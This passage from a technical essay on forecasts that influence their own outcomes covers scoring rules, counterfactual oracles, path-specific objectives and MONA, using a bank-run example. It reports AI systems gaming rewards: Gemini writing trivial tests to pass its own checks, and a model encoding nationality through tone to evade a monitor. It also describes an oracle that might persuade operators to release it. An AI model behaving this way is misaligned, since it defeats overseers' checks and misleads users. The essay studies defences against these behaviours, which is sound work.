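The researchers also generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for questions with five possible outcomes. They dropped 52 runs that took longer than 120 seconds. In the other 948, the distance between the optimal report and the resulting probabilities had a mean of 0.100 and a median of 0.076, and it exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. Errors above 5–10% were therefore common. The optimal report's average distance from the self-consistent report was larger, at 0.152.

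The readers' responsiveness correlated only moderately with the error (0.31). The distance between the self-consistent forecast and an even spread over the five outcomes correlated more strongly with it (0.41). These simulations show that sizeable errors can occur without specially constructed readers, but simulations with random matrices cannot establish how often real audiences would produce such errors.

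### Scores that make the best report nearly accurate

A newspaper that cannot change its readers could still change G. For any smooth proper rule, the error at an optimum strictly between 0 and 1 is f′(p)g(p)/g′(p), so the designer wants g to be small compared with its own slope. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, which can be written as

S(p, q) = e^(Kp)(1/K + q − p)

Here g(p)/g′(p) = 1/K for every report, so the error is at most L_f/K, and the designer can make it as small as desired by raising K. A mirrored version applies the same formula to the probability of no run. In the original bank-run example, the rules compare as follows:

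| Score | Best report | Resulting chance of a run | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |
| Logarithmic | 0.973 | 0.937 | 0.036 |
| Exponential, K = 50 | 0.927 | 0.916 | 0.011 |
| Mirrored exponential, K = 50 | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.007 |

*Best reports for the same depositors under four strictly proper scores.*

Both exponential rules produce nearly accurate forecasts, but one makes a run very likely and the other nearly prevents it. The graph still contains the path from the report through the run to the score, and with these numbers the predictor still has an instrumental control incentive on the run. The designer has removed most of the inaccuracy but, by choosing one rule over the other, has largely determined whether a run happens. In general, when a yes-or-no question has several self-consistent forecasts, a strictly proper rule gives the highest score to the lowest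 or the highest of them, so no such rule would score 0.6 above both 0.1 and 0.9.

The exponential rule also penalizes errors unevenly. With K = 50, it penalizes the same small error about 500 million times as heavily when the true chance is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. A model trained on this score might learn to forecast well only where errors are penalized heavily. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has this problem, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

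With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all readers with a given L_f. Suppose the newspaper distinguishes between no run, a run that the bank survives and a run that destroys it. The possible reports fill a triangle, and reports with equal values of G form curves across it. For any rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct readers who respond to a shift in the report along one of these curves by moving the outcome probabilities to where G is higher. The predictor gains more from this movement than it loses by misreporting. When L_f is small, the worst-case error under any rule is at least proportional to L_f, though a particular rule may still work well for a particular audience.

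### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues prove a general impossibility result for classical proper scores when forecasts affect outcomes. One of their remedies is to score the predictor on an unbiased estimate of the distance between its forecast and the probabilities it produces. This removes the part of the score that rewards predictable outcomes.

For a yes-or-no question, such an estimate needs two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, that follow the same report. The score −(p − y₁)(p − y₂) then has an expected value of −(p − f(p))². In the bank-run example, this expected value is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 and negative everywhere else. Every optimal report is therefore self-consistent, and the predictor has no reason to choose one over another.

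The graph still admits the control incentive, and the model has it. If the predictor reported 0.1 but depositors reacted as if they had read 0.9, the average score would fall from 0 to −0.64. The second outcome is hard to get in practice because a bank either suffers a run after a given forecast or does not. The newspaper would need a second, comparable bank whose depositors received the same forecast and reacted in the same way.

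### Fining the predictor for misreporting

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* adds audits, with an expected fine that grows with the distance between the report p and the chance q that the event would happen if the forecast had no influence. With a strictly proper score, unless q is 0, 0.5 or 1, no fine is large enough to make q the best report in either of the paper's two models of readers. This is because a very small departure from q adds almost nothing to the expected fine, while the gain from influence grows in proportion to the departure.

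In the drift model used earlier, take an expected fine of c(p − q)² and the quadratic score. If c is greater than 4α − 2, where α is again the strength of the forecast's pull, the best report is

q + α(2q − 1)/(c + 2 − 4α)

or the nearest end of the scale if this falls outside 0 to 1. With α = 0.25 and q = 0.3, the predictor reports 0.2 without a fine and 0.29 when c is 9. The graph still admits the incentive to influence the run, and the fine reduces the distortion without eliminating it.

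The paper's other model, reversion, produces the opposite bias. In this model, a near-certain forecast moves the event towards even odds, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day. The predictor then gives likely events too low a probability and unlikely events too high a probability. A designer who does not know how readers will react therefore cannot correct the forecasts by shifting them all in one direction.

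The paper's solution is to give the predictor a constant reward whatever happens and keep the fine. The predictor then does best by reporting q. This changes the graph because the run no longer directly affects the score. If the auditor judges the report without using the run as evidence, the graph admits an incentive to influence the audit's verdict but not the run.

The weakness is that somebody has to know q. The paper acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true one, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. Audits suit human experts better than algorithms, since a court can, for example, subpoena a financial institution's documents.

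### Making predictors compete

Hudson starts from conditional forecasts, which give the outcome probabilities for each action the reader might take. The scorer uses only the forecast for the action taken. If the actions are specific enough, the forecasts can influence the outcome only by influencing which action the reader chooses.

Hudson's example is an intensive care unit with a type of patient who has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the predictor is honest, the hospital gives the care, and the predictor's quadratic score is 0.68 on average. If the predictor instead reports a 95% chance of death with extra care, the hospital withholds the care, so the false forecast is never tested. The predictor is then scored only on its correct forecast of 90%, which earns 0.82 on average. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning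 one that treats all outcomes alike, can guarantee that a decision-maker with a single predictor chooses the best action.

Hudson proposes scoring several predictors jointly. Each receives its own proper score minus the average score of the others, and for each action the hospital uses the most favourable forecast. If two predictors are both honest, each scores 0. If one misreports the outcome of the care, the hospital follows the other, and the one that misreported scores −1.125. If both give the same false forecast, each scores 0, but either could gain 1.125 by switching to the honest one. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action. Among symmetric scores, only this zero-sum form gives such a guarantee, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce the same incentive by accident.

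The graph still has a path from each report through the hospital's action and the patient's survival to the score, so it admits a control incentive on the action and on survival. But when the other predictor is honest, the model's numerical values remove that incentive, because two identical honest reports always earn the same proper score and the difference is 0 whether the patient lives or dies.

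This result assumes that all the predictors have the same information. Suppose the second predictor knows nothing and gives every patient a 50% chance of dying, whatever the hospital does. Its quadratic score is always 0.5, so subtracting it doesn't change the first predictor's incentives. If the hospital averages the two forecasts, the first predictor scores 0.18 by being honest and 0.32 by lying about the care.

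Hudson tested joint scoring in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training could exploit the predictions' effect on the decision. Models scored alone became very accurate about the action taken, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's utility levelled off. Under joint scoring, accuracy and utility both kept rising. In one version, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network so that the same model gave two slightly different predictions. This worked about as well as using identical predictions, but Hudson did not test predictors with very different knowledge.

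## Counterfactual oracles: scoring only the answers nobody reads

Fines, competing predictors and specially shaped scores all leave a causal path from the report through the run to the score. A counterfactual oracle breaks this path because its designers never score an answer that anyone has read. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed it for the worst case of a question-answering system so persuasive that at least one of its possible answers would convince its operators to release it.

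### The procedure

1. Someone asks a question that later events will settle, such as whether a bank will suffer a run next week. The oracle gives its answer.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Hiding it is called an erasure event, and it has a small probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
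4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R′ = I_E · R

where R is the ordinary score, E is the erasure event, and I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. In the standard diagram E and R already stand for the evidence and the readers' actions, so from here on H replaces I_E, and the score is U = H · S(D, Y).

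Let ε be the probability of erasure and q₀ the chance of a run when nobody reads the forecast. A report of p then has an expected reward of

(1 − ε) · 0 + ε · S(p, q₀) = ε · S(p, q₀)

Neither ε nor q₀ depends on p. Multiplying a strictly proper score by a positive constant does not change which report maximizes its expected value, so the best report is q₀, the honest forecast for the case where nobody reads the answer. With ε = 0.05 and q₀ = 0.3, a report of 0.3 gets an average reward of 0.029. A report of 1, which was the best choice for the predictor whose published forecasts were scored, gets an average of −0.02. The oracle also gains nothing from an answer that would persuade readers to release it, because the answer can persuade them only if they read it, and then the reward is 0.

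### Two ways to draw the oracle

Everitt and colleagues use a separate diagram for each result of the draw. In read mode, the score is always 0, so they remove the arrows into it. In scored mode, they remove the arrow from the answer to the world. Both changes break the path D → R → Y → U, so neither diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the run.

In the response test, the accounts are requisite in scored mode, and the path C → E → D gives the loans a response incentive, as for any unread forecast. In read mode every report earns the same, so the accounts are useless. An optimal oracle still responds to the loans when people read its forecast, but only because it must choose its report before it knows which mode applies.

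That makes the two modes a single decision, but drawing it as a single graph brings back a difficulty. With H added as a node, the graph needs the arrow D → R for the weeks when people read the forecast and the arrow Y → U for the weeks when they do not. It then contains the path D → R → Y → U, so by the path test it admits a control incentive on the run. The model has no such incentive. If H = 0, the score is 0 whatever the run does, and if H = 1, a different report would have left the run unchanged. The two sides of the definition are therefore equal for every setting of the noise terms. The graph cannot show that D → R and Y → U are never active together.

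A twin network can. This device, which Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994, draws the actual world beside a counterfactual copy that shares its background causes. Everitt and colleagues use it for the counterfactual oracle. For the bank run, with Y* as the outcome in the copy where nobody reads the forecast, the arrows are

C → E → D → R → Y, C → Y, C → Y* → U, D → U

The report affects the actual run Y, which has no path to the score, but cannot affect the copy Y*, which does. One graph is therefore enough to show that the control test is passed. The accounts are still requisite because the loans affect Y*, so the response to the loans also remains. Redrawing the graph does not change the problem, because nobody has read the oracle's answer when it is scored, and Y and Y* are then the same.

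| Diagram | Control incentive on the run | Response incentive on the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Read mode alone | no | no |
| Scored mode alone | no | yes |
| Both modes in one graph | yes (though the model has none) | yes |
| Twin network | no | yes |

*What each diagram of the counterfactual oracle admits.*

The actual run is now a side effect, like the share price in the earlier example. The forecast can still change the run, and the graph still admits an impact incentive on it, in Carey's sense.

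### What the random draw has to be like

If the oracle can tell in advance whether its answer will be read, it does best to report 0.3 in scored weeks. In read weeks, every report is optimal because the answer isn't scored, even a report that sets off a run. The oracle has no incentive to cause the run, but it also has no incentive to tell its readers the truth.

A partial clue does less damage in theory, because the honest report is still the only optimal one as long as some chance of erasure remains. But the penalty for any other report shrinks as that chance falls. The average penalty for reporting 1 instead of 0.3 is 0.049 when ε is 0.05, and about 0.0001 when a clue has lowered the chance of erasure to one in ten thousand. Training could easily miss a difference that small.

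*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an Arbital page by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, reaches the same rule from ordinary machine learning. Training data go out of date and contain accidental patterns that fail in use. Christiano proposes to keep training after deployment, on a random subset of the live cases. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, it cannot treat them differently. Wei Dai (2019) states the equivalence in the title of a post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*.

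The draw must also be independent of the answer. Suppose an editor, to avoid alarming people, hides 20% of the forecasts above 0.5 and 5% of the rest. An honest report of 0.3 then has an average score of 0.029, but a report of 0.51 averages 0.098 because it is more likely to be hidden and therefore scored. The graph now contains the path D → H → U, and the oracle exaggerates so that its forecast will be hidden.

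The decision to hide an answer should also be independent of the state of the world, because the oracle forecasts what happens in the weeks when its answers are hidden. Suppose rumours about the bank circulate in half of all weeks, unseen by the oracle, and the chance of a run when nobody reads the forecast is 0.4 with rumours and 0.2 without. If the editor hides forecasts only in weeks without rumours, the oracle will report 0.2 every week instead of the average of 0.3.

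Several questions can share one erasure event, with their scores added, but separate draws would be a mistake. In the earlier example of two questions about one bank, the predictor understated the chance of a loss because a lower figure made a run easier to forecast. With a separate 5% draw for each answer, the newspaper will usually print the first answer in the weeks when it scores the second. An oracle that maximises the total score then reports a 0.33 chance of a loss, when the true chance is 0.5. Hiding both answers or neither prevents the first answer from affecting the second answer's score.

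### The bank run

The counterfactual oracle reports 0.3 for the usual state of the accounts. It has no incentive to steer the depositors, but they still react when the newspaper prints its forecast. Their reaction lowers the chance of a run to f(0.3) = 0.246, so the published number is too high by 0.054.

The predictor that was scored on its published forecasts reported 1, which was wrong by the same amount. Someone who checked only the accuracy of the published numbers could not tell the two designs apart, although one leaves the bank fairly safe and the other nearly destroys it.

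Correcting the forecast by hand does not help much. If the newspaper prints 0.246 instead, the chance falls again, to about 0.195.

Armstrong and O'Rourke produced the same kind of gap in a small experiment. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the prediction. When people did see it, the profit became 70% of its unread value plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its squared error went to zero on those but not on published forecasts. The rule for profits implies that even a perfectly trained network would have a mean squared error of about 19 on published forecasts, if every company comes up equally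 often.

### Erasure in a planning model only

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle whose real answers are always shown. The oracle has two models. The learning model represents the real world, where each possible action is to display some text on a screen. The planning model is a copy of it, except that the people in it always see a blank screen. The oracle works out which answer would best predict the future of the planning model, then displays that answer in the real world.

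In the planning model, the answer affects only the score, so the design passes the control test by construction, as the twin network does. Every real question also gets a usable answer.

The difficulty is now in learning, because the oracle has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, and its records contain no such cases. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to another question, which told them nothing about this one. For the newspaper, these would be the weeks when it wrote about a different bank. But newspapers tend to write about banks that look shaky, so the weeks when it didn't cover a bank may differ in other ways from the weeks when it did.

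The same problem arises beyond Holtman's oracle. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, study systems whose predictions guide decisions in places such as hospitals. Their baseline predictor is the expected outcome, given the same features, if the prediction is not published, which is what a counterfactual oracle reports. Once the system is in use, the causal model and the resulting data are not enough to determine this expectation without either randomised deployment, which erasure provides, or further assumptions. For instance, if certain variables carry the whole effect of publication, as depositors' withdrawals might, it may be enough to measure them both with and without publication.

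Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures thus remove an incentive and also supply the data from which the oracle can learn what happens when nobody reads its answers.

### What hidden answers cost

Those data come slowly. A newspaper that makes one forecast a week and hides 5% of them will score, on average, between two and three forecasts a year. Commenters on Michaël Trazzi's post *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* point out that learning this way could be extremely slow, and that the zero rewards might also mislead the system. The effect depends on the scoring rule. Under the negative Brier score, 0 is the highest possible reward, so a learner that treated the zeros as real scores would rate every published forecast as perfect.

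The thread also contains sensible replies. The developers can skip the update after a published answer instead of recording a zero. They can also train the system on old cases first and use hidden answers only to keep it up to date. This makes the design practical where old cases are plentiful, though it brings back any biases in those cases.

Each hidden answer also needs a real outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the question "will this medical treatment work". The oracle's answer is informative only if, after an erasure, someone actually gives the treatment and reports the result. The automated scorer must also be beyond the oracle's influence, and the world must stay properly uninformed. If the operators respond to an erasure by putting the same question to another oracle, the hidden answer is scored in a world that has read a forecast after all. (A later section considers other predictors'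 published answers.)

Withholding useful forecasts can harm people. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) examine this harm in medicine in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. Their main example is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Doctors give aspirin to patients with high scores, so fewer of them fall ill. A new version of the score fitted to these patients would underestimate their risk. They propose a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. These patients receive the best standard care available without one, and the developers fit the new score to this group alone.

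A larger holdout set makes the score more accurate for everyone afterwards but deprives more patients of a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total loss for a population of N people need not grow faster than N^(2/3). At that rate, the loss per person halves when the population grows eightfold. Holdout sets therefore suit hospitals with many similar patients better than a newspaper that follows a few banks.

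They also rule out the shortcut of learning from patients who received a score but no treatment, because doctors had reasons for leaving those patients untreated. Likewise, weeks in which depositors read a forecast and stayed calm can't replace weeks in which they had no forecast to read.

### Who needs the unread-world forecast

Heitzig objects that the premise of the question is false for anyone who reads the answer. One commenter on Trazzi's post had already made this point, adding that the answers could become arbitrarily wrong. Another hoped that the accidental effects would be small, since the oracle does not search for self-fulfilling forecasts.

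The size of the error depends on the readers. It is the difference between f(q₀) and q₀, which is 0.054 in the bank-run example but 0.275 in the earlier example of a central bank that may step in. The oracle gets no feedback on this error, but the newspaper can measure it by comparing its published forecasts with what followed.

Heitzig is right about readers who want to know what will happen. A depositor deciding whether to leave money in the bank needs the chance of a run after the forecast is published. A hospital estimating how many beds it will fill also needs a forecast that accounts for the effect of publication. The newspaper misinforms these readers if it prints 0.3 as its forecast for next week. The sentence "without this forecast, the chance would have been 0.3" is still true after everyone has read it, but it doesn't give the chance now that the forecast is public.

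Someone deciding whether to intervene may need to know what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. Boeken and colleagues consider a system that raises an alarm for high-risk cases, so that someone acts and the bad outcome does not occur. If the developers then retrain the system on the results, it learns to classify these cases as safe and stops raising the alarm, and the bad outcomes return. To be correct, the system has to estimate the risk there would be without its alarm.

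A self-consistent forecast can also be a poor guide to action. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The doctors treat more intensively when the reported risk is higher. A score of 30% could lead to less intensive treatment and a true risk of 30%. The score would be accurate, but the patient would be worse off than if the doctors had seen the 50% risk without treatment.

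Even when nobody reads the forecast, people still act in ways that affect the outcome. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had always sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A doctor who relied on the rating might send them home. A counterfactual oracle would give the same misleading rating. When its answer is hidden, doctors still send patients with asthma to intensive care, so the best forecast for that case is low risk.

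Zezulka and Genin recommend giving decision-makers a separate prediction for each available action. They write Y⁰ for the outcome without the intervention and Y¹ for the outcome with it. They call predictions of Y⁰ and Y¹ "projections" to distinguish them from forecasts of what will happen, which mix the two according to how often people usually intervene.

Suppose a central bank can lend to a troubled bank, and the chance of a run is 0.3 without a loan and 0.05 with one. If the central bank lends in 80% of such cases when nobody reads the oracle's answer, the forecast for that situation is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10. A central banker who read only that figure might decide that no loan was needed, which would raise the chance to 0.3. The two separate projections, 0.3 and 0.05, show what the loan would achieve. To learn them from cases where its answer was hidden, the oracle needs some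 cases with a loan and some without, and the central bank's reasons for lending must not distort the comparison.

Projections also rest on Zezulka and Genin's assumption that reporting Y⁰ and Y¹ changes which action people choose but not the values themselves. They think this is usually realistic if the predictions stay private to the decision-makers, or are shared with suitable care, and if someone else carries out the treatment. A central banker who reads the two figures in private meets these conditions, but a newspaper's readers don't, because they include the depositors who would cause the run. If the newspaper prints that the chance of a run without a loan is 0.3, and depositors react as they did to the original forecast, that chance becomes 0.246.

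## Replacing the scored variable or leaving out one causal path

A counterfactual oracle has to hide some of its forecasts, which deprives readers of information and gives the designers little data. The designers can instead publish every forecast and change how they calculate the score, so that the predictor gains nothing from the report's effect on readers. The path D → R → Y still exists, but it no longer continues to U.

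### Rewarding predicted clicks

The social media recommender described earlier earns its utility from clicks, and the posts it shows can change users' opinions and so their clicks. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for predicted clicks instead. A separately trained model of the user's original opinions estimates whether the user would click on each post, and the recommender's reward is that estimate:

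Original opinions → Model → Predicted clicks ← Posts → Influenced opinions

The influenced opinions no longer lead to a utility node, so the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on them. The incentive on predicted clicks remains. The designers want to keep it because it gives the recommender a reason to choose posts the user would like.

Holtman gives an example in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021). A site offers a user five links, one after another. The user follows a link to a cat post with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves. The probability for a first panda post is only 0.4, but reading it makes the user so fond of pandas that they follow every later panda link. Five panda links therefore average 2 clicks, against about 0.97 for five cat links, so a recommender that maximises real clicks shows pandas. If the reward is predicted clicks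 instead, every panda link still counts as a 0.4 chance, even after the user has come to like pandas. The recommender then gets no reward for changing the user's tastes, so it shows cats, which get about half as many real clicks.

The edit works only if the model's predictions do not already include the effect of the influence. A model trained on ordinary browsing records would learn partly from users who became panda enthusiasts because of earlier posts, so it would overestimate how often everyone else would click on panda posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered on its own. Holtman replies that learning from one post per user would leave much less data and could make the recommendations much worse.

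Carey later defined the target more precisely, as the clicks a user would give after seeing posts that don't change the user's preferences. Nobody can observe these clicks, because real users have seen the real posts. Carey cites Carroll and colleagues, who inferred these clicks from gradual shifts in users' behaviour over long interactions, under some natural assumptions.

### A forecaster scored against a model

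To apply this edit to the bank run, let m be a model's estimate of the chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast. The newspaper scores the report against m instead of the real outcome:

E → m → U, E → D → U, D → R → Y

The score is S(D, m), the average quadratic score the report would earn if the chance of a run were m, so the best report is m. The run is now a side effect, and the graph admits no control incentive on it or on the depositors. There is no control incentive on m either, because the report cannot change m.

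That makes the edit less useful here than for a recommender, which still has to find good posts. If the model uses the same evidence as the forecaster, its output already provides what the forecaster is meant to predict. The forecaster is useful only if the model is too slow for daily use or relies on evidence that arrives too late. For example, examiners might establish months later how bad the loans were on the day of the forecast. A model that used their findings could train a forecaster that has only the accounts.

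The forecaster also inherits the model's mistakes, and real outcomes never correct them. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.1 for banks with sound accounts and 0.5 for those with shaky ones, as before, but the model ignores the accounts and always gives 0.3. The accounts are then nonrequisite, and an optimal forecaster can report 0.3 for every bank. If nobody read its forecasts, their average score against real outcomes would be 0.58 instead of 0.66. The wanted response to the loans remains only if the model has it too.

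Influence in the training data can do more harm. Suppose the model was trained on data from years in which the newspaper printed 1 for every bank like this one, and runs followed 94.6% of the time. The forecaster then reports 0.946, which leads to a 0.926 chance of a run. It has no incentive to cause runs, but it perpetuates the effect of an earlier forecaster that had one. A model trained on records from before the newspaper published any forecasts would predict 0.3, and the chance of a run after publication would be 0.246, as with the counterfactual oracle.

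### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats the recommender's new reward as a special case of a more general edit. The designers identify the variables that the system should not use as a means to its ends, called the delicate state Z, and compute the utility as if the system's action had not affected Z. An earlier version of the idea came from Chris Olah, and Taylor (2016) helped to formalise it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*.

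Let a be the action under evaluation, ā a default action, and π the policy that the designers assume for any later actions. Up to a constant, the path-specific objective is

U_{π, a, Z_ā}

where Z_ā is the value Z would have had after the default action. This is the same kind of nested counterfactual that the definition of an instrumental control incentive uses, and we compute it in the same two steps. There it tests for an incentive, whereas here it becomes the quantity that training maximises.

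For the bank run, let Z be the readers' actions R. A report d then has an expected score of S(d, f(d̄)), where d̄ is the default report, so the best report is f(d̄). If the default is to publish nothing, the best report is 0.3, the chance of a run when nobody reads the report.

| Default | Best report | Chance of a run after publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0.3 | 0.246 |
| Report 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
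| Report 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.446 |
| Report 1 | 0.946 | 0.926 |

*Path-specific forecasts for the same bank under different defaults.*

None of these objectives rewards the predictor for influencing depositors, but the designers' choice of default can determine whether the bank survives. Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default from a policy that the designers trust. For a newspaper, the natural default is to publish nothing, which leads to the same report as a counterfactual oracle. Carey classifies Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposal as a path-specific objective. Their design hides the oracle's answer so that the default actually occurs, while other designs have to calculate what would happen under it.

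### What the designers have to know

The calculation requires a causal graph, a decision about which variables are delicate, and a way to work out how those variables would behave under the default. For a single forecast, an experiment is enough. The experimenter publishes the default and scores a different report against what happens.

Experiments generally fail over several steps because the action may change a variable that then affects the utility along both a permitted path and an excluded one. That variable would need its new value for the permitted path and its default value for the excluded one, and no experiment can arrange both at once. A simulator can supply both values because it can replay the same noise with a different action.

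Designers without a good simulator can use a rule for how the delicate variable usually changes, or freeze it at its present value. Freezing is easy but can remove responses the designers want to keep. Suppose the predictor's input includes a rumour that will reach depositors tomorrow. With no forecast, the chance of a run is 0.4 with the rumour and 0.2 without it. If the default is "no forecast", the predictor reports 0.4. If the designers freeze withdrawals at today's quiet level, it reports 0.2, because the rumour affects the chance of a run only through withdrawals. A commenter on Taylor's post describes a similar case, in which an AI that ignores effects through its shutdown button also ignores a coin flip that matters only through the button.

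An agent with a path-specific objective can respond to a change in a variable without having an incentive to cause that change. In a toy test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent could take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person was blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushed the person into a river and collected 10. An agent whose path-specific objective treated the person's position as fixed at its present value took the long path. When the experimenters made 10% of this agent's actions random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path.

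### Variables that move together

A model learned from data may not separate the excluded path from the permitted ones. Armstrong and Gorman imagine a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger opponent with an expensive mace. The player loses, comes to overrate the mace, and also learns how to use one. The designers reward the matching system for the purchases that a model predicts the player would have made if their opinion of the weapons had not changed.

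But in the data, opinion and skill always change together. A model in which skill drives purchases fits the records as well as one in which opinion does, and if the system learns the skill model, it keeps pushing the mace. The graph correctly shows no control incentive on opinion, but the system behaves much as if it had one.

The same could happen to a newspaper that excluded only the depositors' fear. Suppose alarming forecasts have always both frightened depositors and lowered the bank's share price. A model that attributes the runs to the lower price would predict a run after a report of 1 even with fear held at its default level, so the predictor would still gain by reporting 1.

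Holtman suggests excluding the second variable as well, but warns that each exclusion weakens the system's ability to maximise purchases. That is a serious drawback for a system designed to sell something. A forecaster can do its job without affecting the outcome, so its designers can exclude every path from the report to the run and keep only the direct arrow from the report to the score.

### Ignoring a variable or holding it still

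Carey's analysis of side effects showed that penalising change in a variable gives the system a reason to control it. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, distinguishes a system that tries not to influence something from one that doesn't try to influence it. A recommender that loses reward when users' preferences depart from a baseline can avoid that loss by keeping users from developing new interests. A recommender with a path-specific objective has no reason to encourage or prevent new interests.

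In the bank-run example, suppose the newspaper subtracts a very heavy penalty from the predictor's score for any change from 0.3, the chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast. The predictor then reports about 0.351, because that report keeps the chance at 0.3. It misstates the risk by about 0.05 to cancel its own effect. With a path-specific objective and "no forecast" as the default, it reports 0.3 and the chance falls to 0.246.

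Carey considers a penalty the better choice when the designers know how a variable should behave and want to protect it from outside causes too. For example, they may want a recommender to suppress posts by people trying to radicalise its users, which a path-specific objective would give it no incentive to do.

A path-specific objective also does not remove side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where people grow more interested in whatever they see. Over 100 random seeds, the path-specific versions slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But preferences still drifted, and even a random recommender caused some drift.

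The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is "stable", Farquhar and colleagues' term for a state where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Their example of a reasonably stable state is people's political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. Depositors' confidence in a weak bank is much less stable, since an honest but alarming forecast may start a run.

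### Leaving out later rewards

The edits so far concern one forecast. A predictor that answers a series of questions can also use one answer to raise its score on another. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes this kind of incentive by training each action only on r^I + r^A, the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. The approval is an estimate of how much the action will help later. If sᵢ is the state that the action aᵢ leads to and T is the last step, the theorem mentioned earlier (Theorem 3.1) reads as follows:

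| Agent | Control incentive on | No control incentive on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | sᵢ, …, s_T and rᵢ, …, r_T | – |
| MONA | sᵢ, rᵢ^I and rᵢ^A | sᵢ₊₁, …, s_T and rᵢ₊₁, …, r_T |

One of the paper's experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve programming problems in two steps. Gemini first wrote ten tests for its future program. Another language model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. Gemini then wrote the program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. The experiment compared two training methods with the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the program influence how Gemini wrote tests. It used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with ten random seeds per method.

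After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was writing trivial tests. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned more measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. The set-up was somewhat artificial, since the prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training. The comparison is still informative because the two methods differed only in which rewards counted toward the first step.

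For a predictor, the equivalent is the myopia described earlier, in which each answer earns only its own score. In the example of two questions about one bank, myopia restores the honest report about the loss and lowers the expected total score by about 0.045. The predictor can still use its first answer as evidence for the second, so the desired response remains.

The developers have to credit each answer with the score for its own question, rather than with whatever score arrives next. Suppose the gloomy answer in the earlier case raises the chance of a run from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected score of the 0.9 forecast then rises from 0.18 to 0.82. If the developers credit the answer with that forecast's score, they reward it for the increase.

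MONA does not remove an incentive that operates within a single step. A published bank-run forecast that is scored on whether the run happens still has the path D → R → Y → U, so the predictor still reports 1. To remove this incentive, the designers would also have to drop the outcome from the reward and rely on approval alone. *MONA* describes the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks as a special case of its method that removes the environment's reward.

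An overseer at the newspaper could rate each forecast before anyone knew whether a run would follow. The predictor would then have a control incentive on the overseer's opinion instead of on the run, and it would gain nothing from sound reasoning that the overseer could not follow. The rating would also have to stay independent of what the forecast later caused. In another of the paper's experiments, a model summarised loan applications and decided on the loans from its own summaries, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. When the researchers based approval of a summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model then made, the model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone.

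## Training without a signal from consequences, and who picks the published answer

A forecaster scored against a model's estimate gains nothing by influencing the outcome, but its forecasts can't be better than the model's. Bengio and colleagues propose training a predictor towards the best estimate that a fixed set of data supports. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, is developing the design under the name Scientist AI.

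The predictor Q takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its probability that y is true given x. The designers choose a prior P₀, which spreads probability over many causal models of the world and favours shorter ones. Conditioning this prior on the dataset gives the Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, data)

Training minimises an objective J that is zero if Q matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. The designers record most text only as evidence of what its author claimed. If a bank's chairman says the loans are sound, the dataset records only that the chairman said so, and the predictor has to infer whether the loans are sound.

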